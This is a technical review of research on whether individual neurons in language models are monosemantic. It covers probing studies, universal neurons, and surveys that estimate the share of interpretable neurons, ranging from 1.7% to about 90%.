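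Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, questioned how much the unit matters. They found such a unit in the original network and, with its sign reversed, in a copy they trained themselves. They then trained classifiers with and without the original unit. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy in percent on four sets of reviews.

| Units available to the classifier | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Amazon | IMDB |
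| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| all | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| all except the sentiment unit | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| only the sentiment unit | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

When Donnelly and Roegiest left the sentiment unit out of the classifier's input, performance barely changed. On the Stanford set, 100 units chosen at random usually did better than the sentiment unit alone. The other units therefore hold plenty of information about sentiment. However, the sentiment unit was still active in the network, so the other units could carry information that had passed through it earlier in the review.

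They also added the word "Wonderful" to the end of each test example. On the Stanford set, this cut the accuracy of the classifier that used the whole final state from 91.76% to 52.17%. The result fits Radford and colleagues' description of the unit as a running estimate of local sentiment. "Sentiment of the last few words" may be a better label than "sentiment of the review", though the test involved all the units, not just this one.

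Neither team tested whether the unit responded only to sentiment. All four datasets consist of opinions labeled positive or negative, so a unit that also responded strongly to recipes or legal documents would have scored just as well. The training data were also unusually favorable to learning a sentiment unit, since the network saw only reviews and sentiment matters a lot for predicting them. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* that a single direction in a transformer's activation space mostly captures sentiment across a range of tasks. A direction can combine many neurons, so this is evidence for a compact representation of sentiment but not for a sentiment neuron.

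### Finding a neuron with a sparse probe

Gurnee and colleagues made the search for such neurons systematic in 2023. They used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a labeled property of the input from a network's activations. A linear probe on a layer with d neurons computes

z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_d a_d + c

and answers "yes" if z is positive. An ordinary probe can use every neuron in the layer. A k-sparse probe can give at most k of them a nonzero weight. With k = 1, the probe is just a cut-off on one neuron, so the best 1-sparse probe identifies the neuron that matches the label best.

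The search gets harder as k grows because there are more possible sets of k neurons. A layer of the smallest model they studied has 2,048 neurons, and so about 1.4 billion sets of three. The team first kept only the neurons whose average activation differed most between positive and negative examples. For small k, they then used an algorithm that provably finds the best set among those candidates. For larger k, they trained a probe on many neurons and repeatedly dropped the ones with the smallest weights.

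"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" (Gurnee et al., 2023) probed for more than 100 features in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and 12,288 to 524,288 neurons. The features included the language of a text, parts of speech, capitalization, elements of scientific papers, and facts about people, such as their occupation. No single neuron matched some concepts well. For example, the accuracy of a probe for false statements kept improving until it used about 1,024 neurons, when it reached 90%, but the researchers suspected that the probe had detected the model's confusion at an unexpected word rather than falsehood itself.

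The team scored each probe by F1, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Precision and recall are more informative separately than combined. High recall with low precision means that the neuron fires on nearly all examples of the concept but also on much else, so it either represents something broader or is polysemantic. High precision with low recall suggests that it represents something narrower. In the 6.9B model, for instance, a neuron found by probing for passive verbs fired on all of them, but also on neighboring prepositions and some other past participles. Another, found by probing for verbs in general, fired on most verbs but not on passive ones. Both neurons respond to grammatical categories that don't quite match the textbook ones.

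Precision also depends on which negative examples the researcher chooses. If a dataset for "politician" contains only people's names, a neuron that responds to anything political would score high. If the negative examples are random words, a neuron that responds to people in general would also score high.

### Neurons for French, Go code and patents

The clearest matches were for context features, which are properties shared by all or most of the tokens in a passage. Gurnee and colleagues had expected this because such features are important and hard to store in superposition (see the theory section). They averaged each neuron's activation over a passage and probed for the passage's language, programming language or source. A neuron that fired only on French nouns would also have a higher average in French passages, so they recorded the best candidates' activations on every token. They found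 neurons that fired almost exclusively in French, in Go code and in U.S. patent documents, and illustrated 21 more such neurons.

Comparing the neurons' responses to the same token in different contexts suggested what they are for. Many programming languages use the keyword "return", but neuron 3108 in layer 6 of the one-billion-parameter model fires on it only in Go. Later layers could use this signal to predict the syntax that follows.

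To test whether the models use these neurons, the team fixed each one at zero for all tokens and measured the change in loss. The loss rose in the neuron's own context and barely changed elsewhere. In the 70M model, removing a single neuron increased the loss on French passages by 8% on average. In the 6.9B model, the increase was only 0.2%. The larger model has 43 times as many neurons, so it probably has other ways of detecting that a text is French.

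The small effect on other text is some evidence of purity because it makes a common second function unlikely, but a rare one could easily go unnoticed. If a neuron had a second function on one token in 10,000, and losing that function raised the loss on those tokens from 3 to 4, the average loss would rise by about 0.003%.

Gurnee and colleagues did not claim to have proved that these neurons are monosemantic, partly because the French neuron also fires on French names in non-French text. Many of the code neurons have the opposite problem and don't fire on comments, the notes that programmers write in ordinary language. One can still call these neurons monosemantic by adjusting the concept to fit the neuron, arguing that a comment in a Go file isn't really Go, or that a French name is a reasonable clue that French may follow. With enough such adjustments, almost any neuron would count as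 monosemantic.

The data also leave some doubt about which concept the neuron represents. The language examples all came from European Parliament proceedings, and the team acknowledged that a probe could pick up a style or topic instead of the language. They added that even the average activation for each token could hide very rare triggers, and that finding them would require reading the top-activating examples from types of text that hardly ever contain French.

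### How a model uses its German neuron

Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) studied a similar neuron more closely in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*. Neuron 669 in layer 3 of Pythia 70M distinguishes German from English with an F1 score of 0.97. Fixing its activation at its average on English text raised the loss on German text by more than 10%.

The German neuron directly raises the probability of common German tokens, while leaving common English ones almost unchanged. It also affects later neurons that recognize the beginning of a frequent German three-token sequence and predict the rest, but only if the German neuron is active. Without it, the loss on a selection of such sequences more than doubled. Quirke and colleagues point out that they chose sequences for which the neuron matters, so the increase isn't typical of German text.

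They suspect that making the later neurons depend on the German neuron reduces interference. Many rare sequences probably share the later neurons, and other text may partly activate them. Requiring the German neuron to be active would suppress those false activations, much as knowing whether a text is code or romance could separate the two meanings of a shared neuron. If this is right, a dedicated neuron for a broad context makes it practical for many narrower features to share neurons.

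The study also showed that a neuron can detect German accurately while having little effect on the model's loss. At some point in training, 229 of the model's 12,288 neurons distinguished German from English with an F1 score of at least 0.85. Most of them soon lost this ability, and most never had a noticeable effect on the loss. Even neuron 669 was an accurate detector long before the model relied on it. Its F1 score reached 0.9 by the 13th saved checkpoint, but removing it at the 20th raised the loss on German by only 0.4%.

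This study gives weaker evidence of purity than the work on French. Quirke and colleagues compared German only with English, and only in parliamentary text, so a neuron that responded to Dutch, Swedish and German, or to every language except English, would also have passed their test.

### Compound words

Neurons for compound words show how much a narrow comparison can miss. Gurnee and colleagues studied 21 compounds. For each, they collected 2,000 short passages that ended with the compound and 8,000 whose last two words matched it in only one position, such as "social" followed by a different word. Many single neurons distinguished the two sets almost perfectly.

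The team then tested the same neurons on much more text. Neuron 111 in layer 1 of the 70M model, which had looked like a detector for "prime factors", also fired on "International Coven" and many other unrelated phrases. The original comparison couldn't have revealed this because it contained only passages with "prime" or "factors".

Top-activating examples would have been misleading in a different way. In 10 billion tokens of training text, 16 of this neuron's 20 strongest activations were on German words beginning with "Schönhe". Someone who looked only at those would have concluded that the neuron recognizes one German word stem and missed "prime factors".

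Although the individual neurons are ambiguous, a few of them together can identify a phrase. The team found three neurons in one layer that all fire on "social security". Each also fires on other phrases, sometimes more strongly, but those phrases differ from neuron to neuron. As an invented example, suppose "social security" activates each neuron at 1, while any other phrase activates one of them at up to 2 and the others at 0. No single neuron can identify the phrase, but the sum is 3 for "social security" and at most 2 for anything else. In the real model, the sum of the three activations separated "social security" from all other observed token combinations almost perfectly.

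Gurnee and colleagues believed that this was the first example of superposition among the neurons of a real language model. The three neurons are clearly polysemantic, and together they contain the information needed to recognize the phrase. It is less certain that the model combines them this way, because the researchers added up the activations themselves. As with the car circuit in InceptionV1, stronger evidence would be a later layer that uses the combination.

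### When the label is wrong

A neuron for the titles of scientific papers had an F1 score above 0.95 on a probing dataset, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations on ordinary text. Both figures can be right because titles made up a much larger share of the probing dataset than they do of ordinary text.

For example, a neuron might fire on every title token and on 1.5% of all other tokens. In a dataset where a quarter of the tokens come from titles, its precision (the share of its activations that are on title tokens) is 96%, and its F1 score is 0.98. If titles make up only 1% of the tokens in actual papers, its precision on those papers is 40%.

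Gurnee and colleagues found that the remaining activations came from section titles. The neuron is therefore a poor detector of paper titles but may be a good detector of titles in general. Its response to section titles was not apparent from the high score, and the raw count made the neuron look less monosemantic than it probably is.

Several other labels changed in the same way. Neurons that seemed to respond to athletes in particular sports turned out to fire on nearly anything related to the sport. The supposed neuron for ice hockey players appeared to be a neuron for Canada. The team found this by calculating each neuron's average activation for every token in the vocabulary.

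Output weights can also reveal unexpected functions. Some neurons always fire on punctuation that ends a sentence, and they raise the probability of most capitalized words, as expected. But they also raise the probability of a few lowercase words, such as "amazon" and "wordpress". The team concluded that the neurons also help to write web addresses, where a period comes before or after such names. Whether this is a second function depends on whether the neurons are described as responding to punctuation or to the end of a sentence.

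### Neurons that recur across models

Probes find only the concepts that researchers have labeled. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, tried to find interpretable neurons without choosing concepts first. They reasoned that a neuron is more likely to represent something meaningful if several models trained from different random starting weights all learn one that fires on the same inputs.

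They compared five copies of GPT-2 medium, each trained on the same data from a different starting point, and did the same for a smaller version. For each neuron i in one model, they looked for the neuron in each other model whose activations correlated with it best over 100 million tokens. They then subtracted the best correlation with random mixtures of neurons and averaged the result over the other models:

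excess correlation of i = average of (best match among neurons − best match among mixtures)

They called a neuron universal if this number exceeded 0.5, though they noted that no particular threshold is correct. In one copy of GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) qualified. The share was similar in Pythia 160M and about 4% in GPT-2 small.

Most neurons have activations that follow a bell curve before the nonlinearity. Universal neurons are usually off and occasionally fire very strongly, as one would expect of neurons that each respond to one specific feature. The team sorted many of them into families. Some fire on a single word or part of a word, and 18 of the 26 letters have neurons that respond mainly to the letter and more weakly to tokens that start with it. Others respond to a position in the text, to a grammatical property such as negation, or to a topic such as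 medicine or places in Japan. Many fire on any text that isn't in English, and comparing German with English can't distinguish these from neurons specific to German.

Universal neurons also tend to have large input weights and strongly negative constants b. The 2023 study found this combination in the early layers of Pythia and interpreted it as a sign of superposition, on the grounds that such a neuron stays off unless its input closely matches one of its many phrases. But a neuron for a single rare word needs the same settings, and universal neurons for single words are most common in the first two layers. The combination therefore indicates that a neuron is selective, but not how many different words or phrases activate it.

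The team took the low share of universal neurons as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for studying most of what a network does. This doesn't follow for monosemantic neurons, because a neuron can be monosemantic without being universal. For example, one model might have a neuron for all of Latin America and another might have separate neurons for Brazil and Mexico, and all three could be monosemantic even though neither model has a counterpart to the other's neurons.

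A universal neuron can also be polysemantic. If two neurons in different models share a main function that accounts for 80% of the variance in each, and the other 20% comes from unrelated functions, their correlation is 0.8, which would probably be enough to pass the test. The follow-up *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) found that more than 80% of universal neurons remain universal at later stages of training and that removing them significantly increases the loss. These results suggest that the neurons are stable and important, but don't show whether they are monosemantic.

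### Neurons described by their effects

For some neurons, the output weights give a clearer description than the inputs do. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in GPT-2 medium that changes the probability of numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years, but not of most other tokens. They also found suppression neurons, which make a group of tokens less likely. Such a neuron fires far more often when the next token does belong to the group, so someone looking only at when it fires could mistake it for a neuron that promotes those tokens. A neuron that suppresses years, for example, probably fires when a year is plausible but uncertain, and keeps the model from being overconfident.

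Another type, the entropy neuron, has almost no effect on which token the model prefers. It adds a large vector to the residual stream in a direction that hardly affects any particular token. The final rescaling step then shrinks everything else, which makes the model's prediction less certain. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) confirmed this mechanism in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. An entropy neuron may have only one job, but that job isn't defined by a concept in the text, so the usual definition of monosemanticity doesn't fit it well.

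In GPT-2 Large, researchers traced part of the choice between "a" and "an" to one neuron near the end of the network. Copying this neuron's activation from a prompt that should lead to "an apple" into one that should lead to "a lemon" restored half of the preference for "an". In a sample of about 10 million tokens, "an" was the top prediction more often as the neuron's activation rose, and always at the highest activations. This is better evidence of a single function than most, because the researchers looked at a wide range of activations and not only the top examples. A similar neuron that they had selected for "though" also promoted "however".

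In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023), Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues found neurons that connect images with words in GPT-J, a model trained only on text. They fed it images through a separate vision network and a single trained layer that converted the network's output into GPT-J's input format. One neuron in layer 14 fired on the parts of images that showed horses, and its output weights favored words such as "horses", "racing" and "ponies". Removing the 6,400 highest-scoring neurons for a caption's main noun reduced the probability of that noun by 80% on average, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. These tests show that the neurons are selective and that the model uses them. But GPT-J learned its neurons from text, so a test of whether the horse neuron is monosemantic would also have to measure its response to text unrelated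 to horses.

### The comma neuron as a candidate for purity

One of the universal neurons in GPT-2 fires approximately if and only if the previous token contains a comma. It is a less impressive example than a neuron for French, but it is better suited to a rigorous test, because a program can label every token in a large body of text without error or human judgment.

The 2024 study measured how well a yes-or-no label explains a neuron's activation by the share of variance it removes:

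score = 1 − [(1 − β)σ₀² + βσ₁²] / σ²

Here β is the share of tokens with the label, σ² is the variance of the activation over all tokens, σ₀² is the variance among tokens without the label, and σ₁² is the variance among tokens with it. The score is 1 if the neuron always has one value when the label applies and another when it doesn't. Unlike a list of top examples, the score covers the neuron's whole range of activation.

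A neuron with a nearly perfect score could still have a rare second trigger. Suppose 5% of tokens follow a comma and the neuron outputs 1 on all of them. If it also outputs 1 on one token in 100,000 that has nothing to do with commas, the score is still 0.9998. The study's 100 million tokens would contain about 1,000 such exceptions, and a program could list them all. That is much harder for French, because many of the apparent exceptions would be matters of opinion.

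Gurnee and colleagues themselves raised a reason to expect exceptions. Many universal neurons have near-duplicates in the same model, including 105 neurons that respond to the marker at the start of a text. Using several neurons for one feature seems wasteful. The near-duplicates may be polysemantic, firing together on a common feature while each also responds to its own set of rarer features. Or they may make partly independent errors, so that several together give a more accurate signal. The team found that very few of these neurons have nearly identical weights, which is compatible with both explanations.

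The tokens on which the activations of two near-duplicate neurons differ most would be a good place to look for second triggers. The neurons' shared function doesn't explain these differences, so they are either noise or responses to something that activates only one of the two. If these tokens cluster around recognizable words or topics, the neurons are polysemantic.

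## Surveys of whole language models

Researchers chose to study the neurons for French, commas and years because they looked promising, so these neurons can't show how common such cases are. Surveys score neurons picked at random, or every neuron in a model. Their results vary widely. In 2022, about 35% of the neurons in ordinary language models seemed to have a clear meaning. In 2023, an automated method explained 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL reasonably well. In 2026, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function.

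### Two minutes per neuron

In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tested whether a different nonlinearity would make neurons easier to interpret. They trained ordinary and modified transformers at five sizes, from one layer to 64, and picked 60 neurons at random from each model. Three members of the team rated the neurons without knowing which kind of model each came from. For each neuron, they typically saw 20 text snippets with the strongest activations highlighted, and spent one or two minutes looking for a theme. They counted a neuron as interpretable if a single rule or category, such as the word "apple" or any phrase about music, explained at least 80% of its strongest activations.

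About 35% of the ordinary neurons passed, with little difference between model sizes. With 60 neurons per model, the margin of error for each is about 12 percentage points, so moderate differences could have gone unnoticed.

The test was lenient in some ways. A neuron could pass even if a fifth of its strongest activations were unrelated to the rest, and weaker activations hardly counted. The raters also didn't see examples of the theme that didn't activate the neuron, so a neuron that fires only for jazz could pass as a neuron for music. On the other hand, two minutes may be too short to recognize a subtle concept.

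The raters also disagreed about how strict to be. One passed about 20% of the ordinary neurons, and the other two passed about 40%. When they discussed this afterwards, the stricter rater seemed less willing to ignore weak activations. The team later became more pessimistic about the measure, because top examples show only whether a neuron is monosemantic when it fires strongly.

The modified models used a function called SoLU, short for softmax linear unit:

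SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Here x is the list of sums for all the neurons in a layer. Softmax converts the list into positive shares that add up to 1, with the largest values getting most of the total. Strong neurons suppress weak ones, so (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A single 4 among zeros stays close to 4, but four 1s shrink to a quarter each. A feature therefore loses most of its strength if the network spreads it over many neurons, which should push the network toward giving each feature its own neuron.

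With SoLU, the pass rate rose to about 60% in models of up to 40 layers. In the 64-layer model, it was 42%, compared with 33% for the ordinary version. Elhage and colleagues suspected that neurons in the largest model represent more sophisticated concepts, which take longer than two minutes to recognize, but had no direct evidence.

On its own, SoLU also made models perform like ordinary ones that were 30% to 50% smaller. The team restored the performance by adding LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of the layer's activations and divides the result by their spread. But LayerNorm partly undoes SoLU's suppression of features spread across several neurons. In a layer of eight neurons, for example, if one feature raises a single neuron to 4 and leaves the others at 0, SoLU outputs 3.5 for that neuron. If another feature raises four neurons to 1 each and leaves the rest at 0, SoLU outputs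 only 0.18 for each of the four. LayerNorm then turns the 3.5 into 2.6 and the 0.18 into 1, so later layers can easily read both features. The raters saw the activations from before LayerNorm, where a feature like the second is almost invisible.

One member of the team looked for this effect in a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". He sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fit that description. Among weak activations, many more examples failed to fit after LayerNorm than before it. The check was informal, and he knew which examples came from before LayerNorm and which came from after.

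Elhage and colleagues regarded the recovery in performance as circumstantial evidence for superposition, since the models improved once they could spread features over neurons again. That is reasonable, but LayerNorm can also help a network train for unrelated reasons, which is why the team had added it. The extra LayerNorm also seems to affect interpretability by itself, because a 16-layer model with it but without SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary and SoLU versions.

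### Explanations written by GPT-4

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, replaced the human raters with GPT-4 and applied their method to all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 first read texts that activated a neuron, along with the activations, and wrote a short explanation. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* gives the example "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment". GPT-4 then used only the explanation to predict how strongly the neuron would fire on each token of a text. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations, so a perfect explanation would score 1.

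A correlation of about 0.7 means the explanation accounts for half the variance in the neuron's activations. Only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%, scored higher. More than 1,000 scored at least 0.8, though OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, a summary of the work, describes most of these as not very interesting.

A neuron scores well only if its trigger fits in a short sentence, GPT-4 finds that trigger, and GPT-4 can then use the sentence to predict the neuron's activations accurately. GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than humans did, and more capable models wrote explanations that scored higher on average. OpenAI also pointed out that a neuron could represent a single concept that people have no word for. The 1.7% is therefore a poor estimate of how many neurons have a clear meaning, and it is probably too low.

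A high score also doesn't show that a neuron has only one function. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that the 2023 scores came from a mixture of the strongest examples and random text. A neuron that rarely fires is at zero on most random text, so the score mainly measures whether the explanation distinguishes strong activations from none.

Suppose that 5% of the tokens in such a mixture fit the explanation and activate the neuron at 10, and that another 5% are unrelated to the explanation but activate the neuron at 2. The explanation would still get a correlation of 0.98, even though half of the tokens that activate the neuron don't fit it.

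*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applied a stricter standard to the same explanations, treating each as the claim that a neuron fires on all texts about a concept and on no others. Even the explanations with the highest confidence in GPT-4's scoring had high error rates. These error rates are compatible with the original scores because the original scoring included few texts that mention the concept without activating the neuron. If a neuron fires only for the names of film characters, the explanation "movies, characters, and entertainment" could predict its strongest examples well and still be wrong about most texts on movies.

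### Rating the whole range of activation

Bricken and colleagues designed their survey to avoid relying on top examples. They studied a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU neurons and trained a sparse autoencoder to rewrite the neurons' activity as 4,096 features. They divided the activation range of each neuron and feature, from zero to its maximum, into 11 bands of equal width and drew examples from every band. One team member rated each band separately without knowing whether he was looking at a neuron or a feature. The rating, out of 14, reflected how confident he was in an explanation, how specific the explanation was, and whether it fit both the activations and the output weights.

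The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The median band of an autoencoder feature scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (messages that browsers send to websites) and Korean text, which are hard to describe together except by listing them.

The median of 0 is compatible with the 35% in the 2022 survey. It means only that at least half of the neurons scored 0. About 65% of ordinary neurons failed in the 2022 survey, so the median neuron failed there too. The newer ratings also come from one person and a small sample of 412 bands from a total of 162 neurons and features.

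An automated test showed a smaller gap between neurons and features. Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote explanations based on what activated each unit, then used them to predict which tokens the unit makes more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% by chance. So the explanations of neurons contained only a little information about what the neurons do.

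The model's size may explain part of the low rating. It has to process citations, code and Korean with 512 neurons, while GPT-2 XL has 600 times as many. However, in the 2022 survey, ordinary models with one to 64 layers had about the same pass rate, which suggests that size matters less than one might expect, at least for the strongest activations.

The nonlinearity may matter too. Both teams looked for units that respond to base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. In a one-layer SoLU model, Elhage and colleagues found a neuron that appeared to fire only on base64 and raised the probability of the mixed-case strings typical of it. In the ReLU model, the neuron that best matched an autoencoder's base64 feature had a correlation of only 0.18 with it, and also fired on other code, HTML labels and parts of web addresses. We'd expect this difference if SoLU encourages features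 to align with single neurons, although a weak second function would have been easier to miss in the SoLU model.

A low rating doesn't by itself show superposition. Bricken and colleagues had also trained models with very sparse activations, in some cases with only one active neuron at a time. This removed superposition, but many neurons were still polysemantic. An example with four equally common features, A to D, shows why. The features never occur together, and each determines the next token. The network has one neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for A, the network predicts A's token perfectly but can only split its prediction evenly among the other three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the network always splits its prediction between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The polysemantic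 neuron therefore gives a lower loss even without superposition.

### One neuron, three datasets

All these surveys depend on the texts that researchers use. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed how misleading a single dataset can be. In BERT, a language model that reads a whole sentence at once, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 looked like convincing evidence for a different concept in each dataset. The top examples from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with a date and described an event. Those from novels described people pulling out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie.

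To find out how common this is, the team showed annotators sets of ten sentences without telling them how it chose each set. A set contained the top examples for one of 25 neurons, the top examples for a random direction in the same space, or random sentences. Two annotators judged each set, and the table shows how often both found a pattern.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets in which both annotators found a pattern |
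| --- | --- |
| top examples for a neuron | 80% |
| top examples for a random direction | 82% |
| random sentences | 14% |

Across the study's four datasets, each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns. Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons for this. First, sentences from different datasets occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, so the top examples for the same neuron come from different places. Second, similar sentences lie close together, so the top ten in almost any direction tend to resemble one another. Third, some people see patterns more readily than others; one annotator recorded 40 patterns for 25 sets, while another recorded 23 patterns for 40 sets.

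The neurons did carry some consistent information. The team measured whether a word became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. Within a single dataset, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, and about 1.6% showed a trend in the same direction in all four datasets. The 1.6% figure is far more than chance would produce, but most trends found in one dataset don't hold across all four.

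However, the study's "neurons" are the 768 numbers that BERT's last layer outputs for a special token at the start of the sentence, not neurons in the sense used here. These numbers don't come straight from a nonlinearity that acts on each one separately, so there is little reason to expect them to be more meaningful than random directions. The study therefore leaves open whether MLP neurons are more meaningful than random directions. Its warning about top examples and narrow datasets applies to any unit.

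The illusion casts more doubt on the 2022 human ratings than on the other two surveys so far. Like the BERT annotators, the raters looked for a theme in the examples that activated each neuron most strongly. The survey didn't include random directions for comparison, so we don't know how often raters would have found a theme in meaningless units. The comparison between SoLU and ordinary models is more reliable than the 35% figure, because the raters judged both kinds of model in the same way.

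The GPT-4 scores are less vulnerable to the illusion, since a theme that the rater only imagined won't predict activations. But a theme that holds only in one dataset can predict activations on more text from that dataset. OpenAI acknowledged that even its high-scoring explanations could do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text. The low ratings of Bricken and colleagues' neurons are the least affected, because the illusion makes units look more meaningful than they are. It could have raised the ratings of their autoencoder features, though the use of weak activations and output weights somewhat reduces this risk.

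A more varied collection of text should help. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues this for the Pile, which combines many smaller datasets. Each neuron's top examples in that study came from at least two of them. According to the paper, though, the illusion could still occur if a neuron fires most strongly on only one kind of text. The "prime factors" neuron in Pythia shows that variety alone isn't enough, since most of its top examples were German words with the same stem.

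### Descriptions of every neuron in Llama

Automated descriptions had improved considerably by the following year. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) described all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Because these neurons are gated, the team collected the most positive and most negative examples separately and wrote a description for each set. The texts came from about a million chatbot conversations and ten billion tokens of web pages, so they were more varied than any one of the BERT datasets.

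For each side of a neuron, one language model wrote 25 candidate descriptions based on 10 to 20 of the strongest examples. A second model used each candidate to predict activations on new text, and the team kept the description whose predictions correlated best with the actual activations. As in the 2023 study, the new text combined top examples with random passages. On a sample that people had also described, the automated descriptions scored an average of 0.61 and the human ones 0.55.

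In 2023, GPT-4's descriptions still scored worse than those written by humans. Automated descriptions have since scored higher than human ones. This reflects real progress, but the automated descriptions had an advantage because the team chose each one from 25 candidates for its high score. A person who wrote a single sensible description couldn't test which wording worked best with the scoring model.

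Scores can vary widely between descriptions of the same neuron. One neuron in the last layer responds to fragments such as "ab" in "stab" and "LAB". A description that listed these fragments scored 0.86, one about capital letters scored 0.28, and one about technical information and official documentation scored 0.01. If the method had produced only one candidate description, the neuron could easily have been counted as unexplained.

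Choi and colleagues didn't set a score above which a neuron counts as monosemantic, so their results can't be converted directly into a percentage of monosemantic neurons. They also relied on the strongest activations and acknowledged that some behavior depends on weaker ones. Even a fair description of a neuron's inputs can miss what those inputs have in common. Shone and Dunlap note that the automated description of the neuron that adds "John" to the model's prediction doesn't mention John.

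Some neurons may also score low because a single description has to cover several triggers. *NeuronScope* (2026) presents a method that separates the different patterns in a neuron's strongest activations, and reports higher scores than methods that write one description in a single pass. This makes polysemantic neurons easier to describe, but they remain polysemantic, so a survey that counts neurons with a good description will give a higher figure as such methods improve.

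### The audit of Qwen3-32B

Cammarata's figures come from what he calls preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. He estimates that about 90% of its poles do mainly one job, though many also have minor, related offshoots. About 7% do two related jobs, and the last 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

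He cautions that these numbers depend on the layer, on what counts as one thing, and on how weak an activation must be to be ignored. For example, a neuron for the Titanic responds more weakly to stories of other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. In his experience, including weak activations mostly adds related things and rarely makes a neuron unintelligible. He is somewhat against using the same cut-off for all neurons and prefers to go by each neuron's own range of activation.

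The tools also make mistakes. The Titanic neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat", but the tool used only the preceding text, so the neuron seemed to respond to unrelated things as well. Considering only strong activations, he found that about 97% of the neurons in the sets he examined more closely were not arbitrary mixtures, though he notes that these samples were small.

The 97% is a looser measure than the 90% because it includes neurons with several related jobs, which aren't arbitrary mixtures either. It roughly equals the sum of the 90% of neurons with one main job and the 7% with two related jobs.

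Both of these corrections make the Titanic neuron look cleaner. Closer inspection can do that legitimately, as it did for the neuron that turned out to detect tilted circles. But a fair estimate would require inspecting neurons that look clean at first just as closely, to check for second functions that the tool missed. "The next word is boat" is also quite different from "this text is about the Titanic", even though both relate to ships. Whether to call the boat prediction an offshoot or a second function is partly subjective.

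Cammarata doesn't think a single score is very important. He removed the number from a draft, then put it back because early reviewers felt lost without one. Others worry about how the public will understand such claims. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center responded that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. This is compatible with the 90% figure, because one can know what a neuron responds to without knowing how the model uses it together with millions of others. Elhage and colleagues made a similar point in 2022, writing that labeling every neuron would still not amount to understanding the whole model.

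### Why the figures range from under 2% to about 90%

The surveys differ in almost every respect, as the table shows.

| Survey | Model | Judge | Activations | Criterion | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elhage and colleagues | ordinary transformers, 1 to 64 layers | three team members | strongest | one rule covers 80% | about 35% pass |
| Bills and colleagues | GPT-2 XL | GPT-4 | strongest, plus random text | explanation accounts for half the variance | 1.7% pass |
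| Bricken and colleagues | one layer, 512 neurons | one team member | whole range | rating up to 14 | median of 0 |
| Choi and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | fine-tuned language model | strongest on each side, plus random text | correlation, no cut-off | average of 0.61 |
| Cammarata | Qwen3-32B | automated tool and closer inspection | each side, above an adjustable threshold | one main job, with related offshoots | about 90% |

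The lowest figure, 1.7%, is probably so low mainly because GPT-4 had to write explanations that predicted activations token by token, which is much harder than noticing a theme. The score was also insensitive to weak activations, so strictness about them can't explain why so many neurons failed. The later work on Llama produced much better explanations, but it studied a different model, so we can't tell how much the 1.7% would change with the newer method.

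Newer models may have cleaner neurons, but larger size alone doesn't convincingly explain why. The 2022 pass rate barely changed with size in ordinary models, and the GPT-4 method did worse on larger ones. OpenAI suspected that later layers are harder to explain, and Cammarata also says depth affects his figure. An average over all layers can therefore differ from an average over a few, even within the same model. Applying the 2022 test to Qwen3-32B and the 2026 tool to GPT-2 XL would show how much of the difference comes from the models.

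Counting each neuron's positive and negative poles separately also raises the figure. If 10% of poles fail, between 80% and 90% of neurons have two poles that pass, depending on how often both poles of the same neuron fail. The two poles may also have unrelated functions. In one of Choi and colleagues' examples, a neuron's most negative activations are on texts about the Pacific Northwest, and its most positive ones include those on "Eastern" and "east coast". This could count as one neuron for American regions or as two poles that each represent one region. But separating the signs can't explain the low scores of the older models, whose ReLU and GELU neurons have little or no negative activation.

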